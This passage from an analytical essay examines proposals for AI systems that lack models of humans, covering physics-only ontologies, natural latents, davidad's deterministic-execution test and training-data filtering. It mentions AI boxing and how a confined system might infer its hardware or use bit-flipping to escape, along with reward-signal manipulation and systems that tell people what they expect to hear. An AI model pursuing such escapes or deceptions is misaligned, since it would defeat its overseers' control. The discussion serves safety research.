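The physics-only definition must either forbid or allow the concepts that a machine forms by compression. If it forbids them, the machine can't work out which hole a peg will go through. If it allows them, the ontology is no longer physics-only, and "person" may be one of the additions. A city's particles move very differently depending on what its inhabitants believe and want, so a learner looking for short descriptions of a city has a strong incentive to form the concept of a person. The convergence definition concerns how many different learners would settle on the same concepts.

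One possible solution is to allow a higher-level concept only if it can be defined in terms of physics. Temperature would qualify, since physicists can define it from the behaviour of particles. But the test would exclude almost nothing, because "bridge" presumably has a very long physical definition too, and so does "person" if people are wholly physical.

Builders could instead write a list of permitted concepts that includes temperature, genes and bridges but excludes people. That might be a sensible policy, but they would have to choose each concept by whether it concerns people rather than whether it belongs to physics.

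### Stating goals in terms of physics

A physics-only system would also be hard to instruct. XLab points out that a machine whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips needs paperclips in its model of the world. Similarly, builders who wanted every home to be within 800 metres of a transit stop would need a system that could represent homes and stops. Physics already includes distance, but the builders would have to describe a home in terms of particles or fields, and the description would have to fit every flat and houseboat but no office or garden shed. Wentworth says that his quantum-field AI would need a full quantum-level specification of any human instruction.

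Even if the builders managed to write a goal in terms of fundamental physics, it might stop making sense as soon as the system's understanding of physics improved. In 2011 Peter de Blanc, a researcher at the institute now known as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named this problem an ontological crisis. His example in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* is an agent that has learned classical physics. Its goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers have specified in terms of the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics. Its new ontology doesn't clearly define atoms as objects and may not refer to them at all, so the agent has no obvious way to tell which states are good.

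#### De Blanc's method

De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old ontology to the new one. He writes the goal as a utility function *U*, which gives a number to each state in the old ontology. He then looks for a map *φ* from each state in the new ontology to probabilities over the old states. The value of a new state is the average of *U* weighted by those probabilities.

To find a good map, he requires each ontology to predict what the other predicts. Let *T*₀ˣ and *T*₁ˣ be tables of how the world changes after action *x*, according to the old and new ontologies, and let *φ*⁻¹ be a second map that leads from old states to new ones. (Despite the notation, it need not be an exact inverse.) The agent can predict the result of an action directly with *T*₁ˣ. It can also translate the current state into the old ontology, apply *T*₀ˣ there and translate the result back. The mismatch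 between the two predictions is

D(*T*₁ˣ ‖ *φ*⁻¹ *T*₀ˣ *φ*),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. De Blanc adds up this mismatch over all actions, does the same in the opposite direction, and includes the mismatches in what each ontology predicts the agent will sense. A search program then adjusts both maps to make the total as small as it can.

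He tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent models the corridor as four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, and matched the middle square to the old corridor's two inner squares with a probability of about one half each. The translated goal gave full value to the right-hand end and none to any other square, as most people would expect.

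The same map works less well for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the translation would give full value to the second square of the new corridor and about half value to the middle one, which its programmers had never considered. The map translates the ends of the corridor well because the agent can sense them, but the inner squares all look alike to it.

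De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It handles only models with a finite number of states, assumes that the agent's senses and actions stay the same, and takes too much computation for very large ontologies, such as a quantum description of a city.

#### Why physics is a poor place to anchor a goal

Any system that can revise its concepts may face an ontological crisis, whether or not it is physics-only. XLab worries that a system with carefully specified safety properties could stop believing in human beings and do something catastrophic as a result. But goals stated in terms of fundamental physics seem especially vulnerable. Scientists have replaced their account of fundamental physics several times since the ancient Greeks, while XLab notes that the concept of a dog has changed much less. Physicists kept using thermometers after they revised their account of atoms. A goal about temperature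 can survive that kind of change if the system has the concept of temperature, which the physics-only definition forbids.

The builders could try to lock the system's ontology so that its physics never changed, but then it could never correct a mistake in that physics. XLab also says a locked ontology might severely limit a system's ability to learn, because some new beliefs require new concepts.

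Another option is to define the goal by what the system senses, such as a number arriving on a reward channel, since the possible sensations don't change when the system's theory of physics does. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the signal is only a proxy for what the builders care about, and the system may seek to manipulate it. If the signal comes from people rating the system's proposals, the system is also being trained for approval again, which the restriction was meant to help avoid.

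### What overseers would be able to read

XLab worries that advanced systems will think in terms of exotic physics that overseers cannot follow. It compares these systems to a modern physicist trying to explain electronics to people in the year 500. Even if the systems could explain themselves, overseers would struggle to tell whether the explanations were honest.

A physics-only system could be unreadable even if it used textbook physics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the safety researcher whose views Wentworth's post discusses, commented that he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. But overseers might know every term a physics-only system used and still be unable to tell that a list of 10²⁹ particle positions described a footbridge. They would need a second program to translate, and would have to trust that program to translate correctly.

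This restriction is a problem for Garrabrant's plan to have overseers police the boundary between people and other subjects. In a physics-only system, a simulated inspector and a simulated steam pipe would both appear as field values changing over time, so the restriction would hide that boundary from the overseers.

The physics-only proposal would deliberately create much the same situation that *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes, in which human concepts have no faithful translation into an AI's ontology. In Wentworth's account, people could not reliably give such an AI instructions, and inspecting its internals would yield at best weak rules of thumb that did not generalise well. They also could not count on corrigibility, the property of letting people correct or shut down a system, unless the concept turned out to be simple enough to translate even into a very alien ontology.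 Wentworth puts the probability that AI concepts will be this alien at perhaps 10–20%, and he thinks disaster is very likely if they are.

The comparison isn't exact, because Wentworth is discussing vastly superhuman agents that pursue goals across the whole world. A human-independent design also gives up some of what he lists as lost anyway, such as the ability to give the system human values. But builders of a materials-design program still need to tell it what to make, inspect its work and switch it off.

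### Higher costs for a limited system

Part of the argument for the definition is correct. A system with limited computing power that lacks psychological concepts and can't form them will be very bad at predicting people. Dennett gives the example of throwing a brick at someone. Anyone who understands people can predict that the person will duck, but nobody will ever be able to predict it by tracing photons from the brick to the eye and signals from nerve to muscle.

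The prediction contest in *True Believers* shows the same contrast. A woman learns by telephone that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour and will pick up a bottle of wine on the way. A human who overhears this predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but he has to calculate every physical event along the route, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles from the house. He can't understand how the human made it with so little information.

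XLab claims only that the restriction would make psychology harder to model, which is surely true for a limited system. But builders want social reasoning to become difficult while engineering stays easy, and a physics-only ontology makes both difficult. A ten-tonne steel footbridge contains roughly fifteen times as many atoms as an adult, so the bridge is the larger problem at the level of particles. Steel is much more regular than a person, which ought to help, but a system can exploit that regularity only by using concepts such as "crystal" and "beam", which the restriction excludes.

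A looser restriction that allows the concepts of mechanics, chemistry and materials science but withholds psychology would work better. The system could then feasibly design the footbridge, and it would start without a ready-made way to predict the people crossing it. How long that lasted would depend on its data and whether it could form new concepts. If it had pedestrian counts and a reason to predict the load on the deck, it could learn that the bridge fills up at half past eight on weekdays. It would then have a human model, even without the concept of a job.

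## Concepts that any capable observer would form

The convergence definition allows a system to use high-level concepts that capable learners with other bodies and purposes would also form, because those concepts reflect the structure of the world rather than human needs or senses. For example, the system could use the concept of temperature but not green.

How many concepts pass depends on how far learners converge. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that they largely do, because some summaries suit the physical world so well that a wide variety of minds will end up using roughly the same ones. His main example is a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so even a tiny initial error soon makes it impossible to predict how individual molecules will move. The collisions leave only the total energy, the number of molecules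 and the size of the box unchanged, and after a short time nothing else helps with prediction. Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, stresses that this is a fact about the gas, so it holds equally for a human, an alien and a superintelligence.

### Natural latents

A latent variable, or latent, is something a model doesn't observe directly but uses to explain its observations. For example, a coin's bias is latent because people see only the flips. Suppose the observations come in two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent Λ natural if it meets two conditions.

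The first condition is mediation:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ).

Once Λ is known, knowing one part doesn't help predict the other. The second condition, redundancy, is that either part alone is enough to recover Λ. In practice this holds only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell require the remaining uncertainty H(Λ | *X*ᵢ) to be at most a small number ε of bits for each part.

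*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes a weaker form of redundancy used in earlier work, which requires that an observer can recover the latent when any one part is missing. Suppose a coin lands heads 700 times in 1,000 flips. Removing any one flip changes the estimate of its bias only slightly, from 0.7000 to either 0.6997 or 0.7007. A commenter on *Natural Latents The Math* made the same point about averages, which barely change when one person drops out of a sample, however much the people differ.

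The stronger form fails if each flip counts as a part, because a single flip reveals very little about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell avoid this by treating batches of flips as the parts. With two batches of 1,000 flips, either one will usually give the bias to within about 0.03. Once the bias is known, the first batch doesn't help predict the second. The bias is therefore approximately a natural latent.

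Other summaries of the same flips meet only one of the conditions. Unless the coin is nearly fair, it is easy to tell from either batch which side came up more often. But this summary does not mediate, because if the first batch had 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and knowing only that the coin favours heads does not account for this. A complete record of the first batch does mediate, trivially, because it leaves nothing to learn about that batch. However, it isn't redundant, because the second batch doesn't reveal the order of the flips in the first.

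#### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂ but may explain them with different latents. Each agent's latent has to mediate, meaning it accounts for the whole connection between *X*₁ and *X*₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural.

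If Alice's latent is natural, both parts contain its information. Bob's latent accounts for everything the parts have in common, so it must contain that information too. Conversely, Alice's guarantee must hold even if Bob uses *X*₁ itself as his latent, which he can do because a complete record of one part always mediates. The guarantee therefore requires that *X*₁ alone determine Alice's latent. Bob could also use *X*₂, so *X*₂ alone must determine her latent too, which makes it redundant across the two parts.

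The approximate version says how much can go wrong. If Λ mediates with an error of at most ε₁ bits, and each part determines another latent Λ′ to within ε₂ bits, then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂.

In the coin example, all biases are equally likely beforehand, and Λ′ is the side that came up more often in the first 1,000 flips. Someone who sees only the second 1,000 flips has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ′, nearly all of it from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of fair. Mediation is exact, so the theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Λ′.

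The theorem is about translating between observers' latents, and it leaves much open about whether observers converge on the same concepts. For example, Bob's latent might be the record of all 1,000 flips in the first batch. He could estimate the bias from it, but if he never did, a person reading his records would find no concept of bias there. The theorem also sets no limit on how much computation the translation takes, so a model that describes the world in terms of quantum fields could satisfy it perfectly and still be useless to an overseer.

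Wentworth and Lorell offer only an informal argument that minds will converge on natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest summary that mediates between the parts, so a predictor with limited memory or bandwidth should tend to use it. It is also the largest summary that every part contains, so it should suit a system that must work with some inputs missing. Both pressures toward convergence seem reasonable.

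Natural latents do not always exist. Two parts of the world have an exact natural latent only if some feature is certain to match in both and accounts for everything else they share. Where natural latents do exist, Wentworth says the mathematics identifies which information matters at a distance, but not how a mind will represent that information or which laws will connect one summary to another.

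For human-independence, the assumption that Alice and Bob predict the same observations matters most. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with a photograph of a bicycle, whose colour an observer can recover from any small patch. But the colours in a photograph depend on the human eye, so an animal with other receptors would predict different observations, and the theorem would not apply to its concepts. Passing the natural-latent test therefore shows that a concept suits a given body of data, which may itself depend on human senses.

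### Pressures towards alien concepts

XLab gives several reasons why advanced systems might form concepts that people don't have. One is that there may be many workable ways to divide up the world. People chose their concepts partly for practical reasons, so another learner would be unlikely to choose the same ones unless its builders tried to make it do so. This worry doesn't apply to energy in the gas example, because chaos rules out the alternatives, but it is much less clear what would rule out the alternatives to "furniture".

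Non-human concepts may also be better than human ones. A system that has to answer hard scientific questions might invent mathematics that makes them easier. Developing new concepts takes computing power, and using them sometimes does too, but XLab expects this to matter less as systems become more capable. XLab also raises the possibility that the world is fundamentally very different from the human picture of it, in which case a learner would move further from human concepts as its model improved.

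These pressures affect some concepts more than others. XLab thinks perceptual concepts are unlikely to become alien. It defines these as concepts that apply directly to things in the environment, such as tables, trees, food and people, and to qualities such as round. XLab's claim is that a system that has learned to pick out dogs reliably will probably not find a better way to do it than by the features people use, not that every learner will form the concept of a dog. A weak image classifier may rely on confused features and a stronger one on features closer to the human ones, and XLab sees no reason for still stronger classifiers to move away from the human features again.

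XLab thinks theoretical concepts, which describe the basic structure of reality, are very likely to become alien. Scientists keep replacing theirs, and a system past the human level would presumably continue to do so. People make up specialised concepts, such as "pawn", for particular purposes. Different minds are under little pressure to share these, and XLab expects advanced systems to invent many of their own for activities that people have never conceptualised.

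Eliezer Yudkowsky divides concepts differently in a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He expects an AI's concepts to be most like human ones where they only predict the natural world, less so where they concern possible actions, and least so where they depend on the internals of the mind using them. His example of the last kind is "easy to understand". An AI might have no equivalent of effort, and might instead sort problems by how well seven different methods work on them. A commenter on Wentworth's 2025 update similarly doubts that "love" and "humor" would be natural concepts for an AI, because they depend on the architecture of the human mind.

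### Concepts found in AlphaZero

Chess gives the clearest evidence about a learner that never saw what people do. McGrath and colleagues found human chess concepts in AlphaZero, and these are hard to attribute to imitation because the program shared very little with human players beyond the rules of the game.

However, McGrath and colleagues searched the network only for king safety and other human concepts, so their method could not show how much of its knowledge lies outside them. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and her colleagues tried to find concepts outside that set. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. Using both the network and AlphaZero's search through possible continuations, they looked for directions that involved as few of the network's units as possible and accounted for whole plans.

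They then kept only the candidates that were novel and teachable. To judge novelty, they compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games with its activity on human games, and kept a concept only if it contained information that the human games lacked. A concept was teachable if another AI agent with no knowledge of it could learn it and use it on a task.

Finally, they turned the surviving concepts into chess puzzles for four leading grandmasters. In one, most players would capture a pawn or piece with a rook on the king's side. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to the back rank to regroup on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage. After studying AlphaZero's moves in examples of each concept, all four grandmasters found its choices more often than before. The sample is small, and some of the gain may have come from practice, though players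 at that level gain little from a few more puzzles.

The result complicates the convergence definition. Generations of strong players had not formed these concepts, so they are not convergent in any simple sense, yet people could learn them from examples. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players make assumptions about which ideas apply in which positions, and that AlphaZero combines many of the same ideas more freely. If that is right, human players and AlphaZero differ less in their concepts than in when they apply them. For an overseer, it may be enough that people can learn a system's concepts, whether or not they would have formed them on their own.

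### Agreement between vision and language models

Other evidence comes from comparing networks with each other. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that networks trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in the same way as they grow more capable. They gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, or a point in space, and inputs it treats as similar lie close together. For each image-caption pair, Huh and colleagues found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many were the same. More capable language models had more neighbours in common with the vision models.

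The overlap was small in absolute terms. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with one vision model and one language model and found a score of 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of a million or more items.

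A larger collection is a harder test because it contains closer neighbours. Among 1,024 images, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so both models pick it. Among millions, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection, to one per hundred items, agreement held steady. They conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions raised agreement until it levelled off at 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the text explains only part of the gap.

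They also tested the prediction that agreement would keep rising. Among 55 language models, the newer and stronger ones did not continue the earlier trend when the researchers measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge. The trend partly continued when they used older tests of next-word prediction and common sense.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different problem with the original evidence, which is that larger networks can look more alike by chance. Their lists of numbers are longer, which inflates some similarity scores when there are few test items. They also have more layers, so researchers who report only the best match are more likely to find a high score by chance. Gröger and colleagues estimated the chance level by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the images, then corrected the scores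 for 204 pairs of models. The correction reduced the correlation between language ability and the similarity of the models' overall layouts from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between language ability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies that the studies disagree partly because they apply criteria of different strength. For example, two models can agree on which items are neighbours but disagree on every distance. Shi and colleagues also show that the correction can remove a trend when it is applied to the best match among many layers. For one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, the corrected trend kept its direction, so they regard convergence of the overall layout as an open question.

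So agreement on broad categories is fairly secure, and anything finer is in dispute. But even agreement on broad categories is weak evidence about which concepts an arbitrary learner would form, because people chose what to photograph and how to describe it in the captions. Koepke and colleagues remark that anyone would expect agreement on categories, given overlapping internet data. Two networks might both have the category "dog" because dogs really are a distinct kind of thing, or because people constantly photograph and write about dogs, and these experiments cannot separate the two explanations. Learners with no human record in common would make a better test, so AlphaZero is more important evidence here than its narrow subject would suggest.

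### Persons, beliefs and goals

Even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, it would give no protection against human modelling, because "person", "belief" and "agent" may be convergent concepts. They are useful to any learner that has to predict what happens in a city. XLab lists people among the perceptual concepts it thinks least likely to become alien.

Goals also seem likely to be concepts that any capable observer would form. A commenter on Wentworth's post about Yudkowsky agrees with Dennett that treating people as agents makes them much easier to predict. He therefore expects an AI that predicts anything closely tied to human behaviour to represent human values fairly explicitly. Another commenter objected that what people pursue often differs from what they claim to value. The reply was that a predictor needs both, because people use their professed values to understand themselves,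 and this affects what they do.

The translation theorem can make the point more precise. In a reconstruction with invented figures, a transit planner observes what each passenger types into a map app and, later, where the passenger gets off. Each passenger wants one of ten equally popular stops, types that stop 99% of the time, and gets off there 99% of the time. The errors are independent and spread evenly over the other nine stops. The passenger's goal is then close to a natural latent, because it explains why the search and the journey match, and either of them reveals it almost completely.

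Without any observation, the uncertainty about the goal is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. Either observation reduces it to about 0.11 bits. By the theorem, any other latent that fully accounts for the connection between search and journey must determine the goal to within 0.23 bits. A planner that models the connection in this way therefore holds at least 93% of the information about where the passenger wants to go, whatever form its concepts take. It could hold that information by storing the search, but the goal takes up far less memory than a log of keystrokes, so a planner with limited memory has a reason to represent the goal itself.

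A capable observer would also form concepts that depend on the human mind. An AI with no sense of humour would have no use for the concept of a joke in thinking about itself, but it might well need one to predict when a room full of people will laugh. One commenter on the Yudkowsky post expected that he could learn what an intelligent alien species values, or finds easy to understand, without consulting his own feelings. If Yudkowsky is right about where concepts diverge, builders could end up with a system that predicts people well, and so could manipulate them, but lacks the concepts the builders would use to tell it to accept correction.

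Convergence does help with communication and oversight. If a system shares a concept with its overseers, they can use that concept in instructions and have some hope of recognising it inside the system. Wentworth's own plan for alignment is to look through an AI's internal concepts for a suitable goal and direct the system towards it. A shared concept of a person would also help with Garrabrant's proposal that overseers police the boundary between people and other subjects, since the system would draw that boundary roughly where they do.

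How much this helps depends on how closely the concepts match. If systems share only broad categories with people, overseers might be able to tell that a system was thinking about a passenger but still misread what it was thinking. Shared concepts may also not last. XLab worries that a system could suddenly develop new ones and break the tool its overseers use to translate its thoughts, even if the tool had worked well until then.

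## Training data that carry no information about humans

A transit-planning system given data on what passengers search for and where they get off has an incentive to represent where they want to go, whatever concepts it starts with. Its builders could prevent this by withholding that data. The alternate-universe test takes this approach and defines human-independence by the origin of a system's training data.

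davidad set out the test in *Side-channels* (2022). He imagines a universe in which AI is the work of octopus minds made of organosilicon, a material that combines carbon and silicon. Atoms there obey the Bohr model, an early theory in which electrons circle the nucleus in fixed orbits. Training inputs pass the test if they would be just as likely in that universe as in the real one.

His second condition is deterministic execution, meaning the same inputs always produce the same result. He argues that a lab that meets both conditions can keep a task-specific AI from learning any particular facts about human psychology, virology or biochemistry. If he is right, even a superintelligent system could not deduce arbitrary facts about the physical world by pure reasoning.

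### What a deterministic program can learn

Training is a computation that turns data into a network. If the computation is deterministic, the data and the program completely determine the network. Octopus engineers who ran the same program on the same data would then get exactly the same network. Nothing in it could depend on whether people or octopuses had built it, so any fact about people that it contained would have to follow from the data and the program.

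davidad compares two attackers. One who stands outside a computer can use any physical means to find out what it is doing, such as an accurate clock or a sensitive microphone. An attacker that is itself part of a mathematical function has no physics to use. Beyond its inputs, the most it could learn is that whoever is running it has at least a certain amount of computing power, and davidad isn't sure that it could learn even that.

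Ordinary training programs are not functions in this sense. A program that can read a clock might detect that it runs slower for eight hours in every 24, because office workers share the machine, and so learn something about the working day. davidad therefore rules out clocks, network connections and randomness, and asks for error-correcting memory. Builders could presumably still use a random-number generator if they fixed its seed, which would count as another input.

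These precautions limit only the information that gets into the system. davidad thinks it is very difficult to stop information from getting out, because everything that happens in a computer has some physical effect on its surroundings. People will also read the output. A system that passed the test could still change its readers' minds, but it would have no information about them that it could use to do so on purpose.

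### How small leaks add up

In a reconstruction, the test becomes a likelihood ratio. For a set of data *D*, the ratio is

P(*D* | real world) / P(*D* | octopus world),

and the data pass if it equals 1. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio measures the evidence in bits, so data that are twice as likely in the real world give one bit in its favour.

When items are independent, their ratios multiply and their bits add. An item that is 1.1 times more likely in the real world gives log₂ 1.1, or about 0.14 bits. A thousand such items give about 137 bits, or a ratio of 2.5 × 10⁴¹. A learner that started with odds of 10²⁴ to 1 in favor of the octopus world would end up assigning nearly all its probability to the real one.

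In this calculation, every item is evidence for the real world, which is unusual. Suppose instead that some feature appears in 55% of items in the real world and 50% in the other. An item with the feature is 1.1 times as likely in the real world as in the other, but an item without it is 0.9 times as likely and so is evidence against the real world. Items then leak about 0.007 bits each on average, so leaking 137 bits takes about 19,000 items, which is still a tiny dataset by current standards.

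But the ratio compares only two worlds. A learner that has ruled out the octopus universe doesn't yet know any psychology. If octopuses also bargain and bluff, general data about bargaining could pass the test and still help a system deal with people. davidad offers the octopus universe only as an example, so builders using the test would need to compare the real world with many others, including some whose inhabitants never bargain.

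### Self-play in Go and a simulated world

davidad's best example of data that pass is self-play in Go. The builders supply the rules and the program produces the rest by playing against itself, so octopus engineers who supplied the same rules would get the same games. His other example, which he considers riskier but more useful for engineering, is a simulator that applies Newton's laws to semi-rigid objects with random shapes. He does not list what each gives away, but some of it is easy to work out.

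The rules of Go carry a little information about the people who made them. Another civilisation might have preferred a smaller board than 19 by 19. Go associations chose the number of points White receives for moving second, six and a half or seven and a half, after seeing the results of human games. But the rules can be written down in a few thousand bits, and an input cannot, on average, give a learner more bits of information about the outside world than it contains.

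A system trained in the simulator would learn some mechanics, which it could use to design a bracket. It would also learn that its builders are interested in solid objects. How much else it learned would depend on the settings. A library of scanned furniture would reveal the height of a seat, and therefore something about the human body, but random shapes would not. Copying the strength of Earth's gravity would reveal something about the programmers' planet, but they could vary that at random too. The result would be much like the virtual world that Kumar and Garrabrant suggested for training.

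The choice of task also leaks information. A request for a better hearing aid reveals that someone has ears and that hearing can fail. Choosing one task from a million conveys at most 20 bits, and the lab could hide its choice by mixing the task with many random ones. Mixing would help less if the task description had to include details of human anatomy, such as the shape of an ear canal.

### Leaks through the hardware

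Several commenters on davidad's post doubted that deterministic execution would keep out all information about the outside world. One pointed out that even deterministic arithmetic reveals how a computer works. Computers round fractions, so the order of addition can matter. In the usual 64-bit format, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the first two numbers are added first, and to 0.6 if the last two are. If eight processor cores each add up an eighth of a long list, the rounding errors reflect that split. The commenter worried that a system might gather enough of these clues to guess what processor it runs on and find a way to break out.

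davidad replied that any civilisation would probably arrive at binary numbers and similar ways of storing fractions. He would expect at least 10% of alien computers to have subnormals, a special format for numbers very close to zero, so finding them would give a system at most 3.3 bits. He agreed that builders should filter out one feature of number formats that varies between manufacturers. The commenter answered that every design decision adds a few more bits, and that nobody knows how many an AI would need. This is a reasonable worry about escape. It is a weaker one about human models, since the bits describe computers and say very little about people.

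Other commenters raised physical faults, such as cosmic rays that flip bits in memory. davidad cited a US government study that found between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours, and he estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took one to three million device-hours. At those rates, the whole run would have between 0.0002 and 0.06 faults on average. A run a thousand times larger might have up to 60, but they would be random and so carry no useful information about life on Earth.

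Deliberate faults are harder to dismiss. A program can sometimes flip bits by repeatedly writing to nearby memory, and one commenter suggested that a system might use the number of writes this takes as a crude clock. It could then use the clock to exploit known flaws in processors. davidad replied that full determinism already exists in blockchain programs, where many computers must get identical results. He thinks labs could achieve it on the graphics processors used for training without a noticeable loss of speed, if they cared to. Another commenter argued that a single exploitable bug would be enough to defeat the scheme.

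### Tasks that cannot pass

The data are a much bigger obstacle than the hardware. davidad names two large text datasets and one video dataset that are far from free of information about humans, and many useful tasks depend on such data.

This drawback came up in the discussion of *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, a forum post that builds on davidad's two conditions. One participant thought technology was a reasonably safe subject for a confined system, and that the human economy might be safe too. Another replied that the octopuses would have a different economy. Their chemical industry would work with different atoms, and they would need different clothes if they lived under water.

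The same participant gave the example of designing a faster processor. An AI would need to know in detail how present factories work and what tools are available, and would need samples of code and an English description of what the processor should do. At best, a few extremely narrow parts of the job would be the same in a universe with different physics. The first participant accepted that this might be a big concern, but still wanted experiments to show how much a confined system could do.

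The objection seems to rule out the test as a general rule for engineering, leaving it usable only for games, pure mathematics and some simulated mechanics. A looser rule could allow facts about factories and atoms and exclude only facts about people.

### Making human answers hard to predict

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, considered a rule of this kind in 2021 for a question-answering system trained on people's judgements of its answers. The system could get good ratings by answering honestly or by predicting what a human would say. The two policies differ only where people are wrong. If a beam has a crack that shows up on an ultrasound scan but not to the eye, an honest system reports the crack, while a system that predicts the inspector's answer says the beam is sound.

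Christiano worried that prediction might be an easier policy to learn than honesty. Honesty might become easier if the builders hid enough information from the system about people and how the training worked.

Some invented figures show how this could succeed or fail. Suppose that learning to answer honestly takes 1,000 units of effort, while building a model of people from nothing takes 5,000 and using it to answer questions takes another 100. A system that knows nothing about people will learn honesty, because that takes 1,000 units rather than 5,100. But if its other data have already given it nine-tenths of a human model, completing the model and using it to answer takes only 600 units, less than learning honesty. In this example, hiding information about people works as long as the system has less than 82% of the human model.

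Christiano thought that moderate leaks of information about humans might be tolerable, though he was uncomfortable relying on that. Things people make reveal how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them, so he thought a system would inevitably learn some of this. The system could then reuse that knowledge to predict answers, even though it might not need it to answer honestly. Training might produce a policy somewhere between predicting answers and answering honestly.

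He also described a route that hiding would not block. A system could learn to use what people would observe to translate from its own model of the world into theirs, and then report what the world looks like to a human. The training answers alone contain enough information to learn this translation, and the builders cannot hide those answers from a system they are training to answer.

His broadest doubt was that the plan depends on keeping a fixed set of facts secret from an increasingly sophisticated learner. He compared this to security through obscurity, the practice of protecting a system by hiding its design. He had somewhat more hope for making the training process too complicated to predict by having other AI systems take part in it, which he likened to keeping a secret key. He preferred methods that would work even if the AI had a good model of people and of its own training, and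 he planned to return to hiding facts from the AI only if other approaches failed.

### What data filtering achieves in practice

No experiment has tested davidad's or Christiano's proposal directly, but several have removed a subject from a language model's training data and measured what the model could still do. The best-known, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). It aimed to keep the models from learning certain facts about dangerous biology, and used harmless but related knowledge as a stand-in for those facts.

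The strictest filter discarded any document that contained two or more terms from a list of about 6,000. It removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage, and many of these documents were harmless. The filtered models still did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge. They scored near chance on the biology questions when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others.

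The filtered models' ignorance was fairly durable. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for about 10,000 more steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The models improved, but EleutherAI, the nonprofit lab where O'Brien worked, reports in *Deep Ignorance* that they remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered model. Methods that suppress knowledge after training wore off much sooner. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles was enough to undo them, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

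But the filtered models could still reason about the missing facts when given them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt.

#### Larger models and stray fragments

In research experiments so far, filtering has had a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from the training text of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they discarded whole documents, their largest model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power, and removing individual tokens instead reduced this to a seven-thousandth. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues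 (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, likewise found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on subjects such as virology and nuclear physics widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

The difference between removing documents and removing tokens shows how much a model can learn from short fragments of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, learned some basic French from English training documents, a few of which quoted a sentence or two of French.

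A model can also recover part of its ability on a missing subject by training on related data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data of protein language models. They then trained the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, on measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins. The correlation between its predictions and the measured effects for viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, although it had still not been trained on any viral proteins. The correlation was 0.091 higher for an unfiltered model given the same extra training. Training the filtered model on the missing viral proteins restored nearly all the lost ability, for less than $80 of computing time.

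*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) made medical knowledge harder to relearn by actively suppressing it during training as well as filtering it from the data. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

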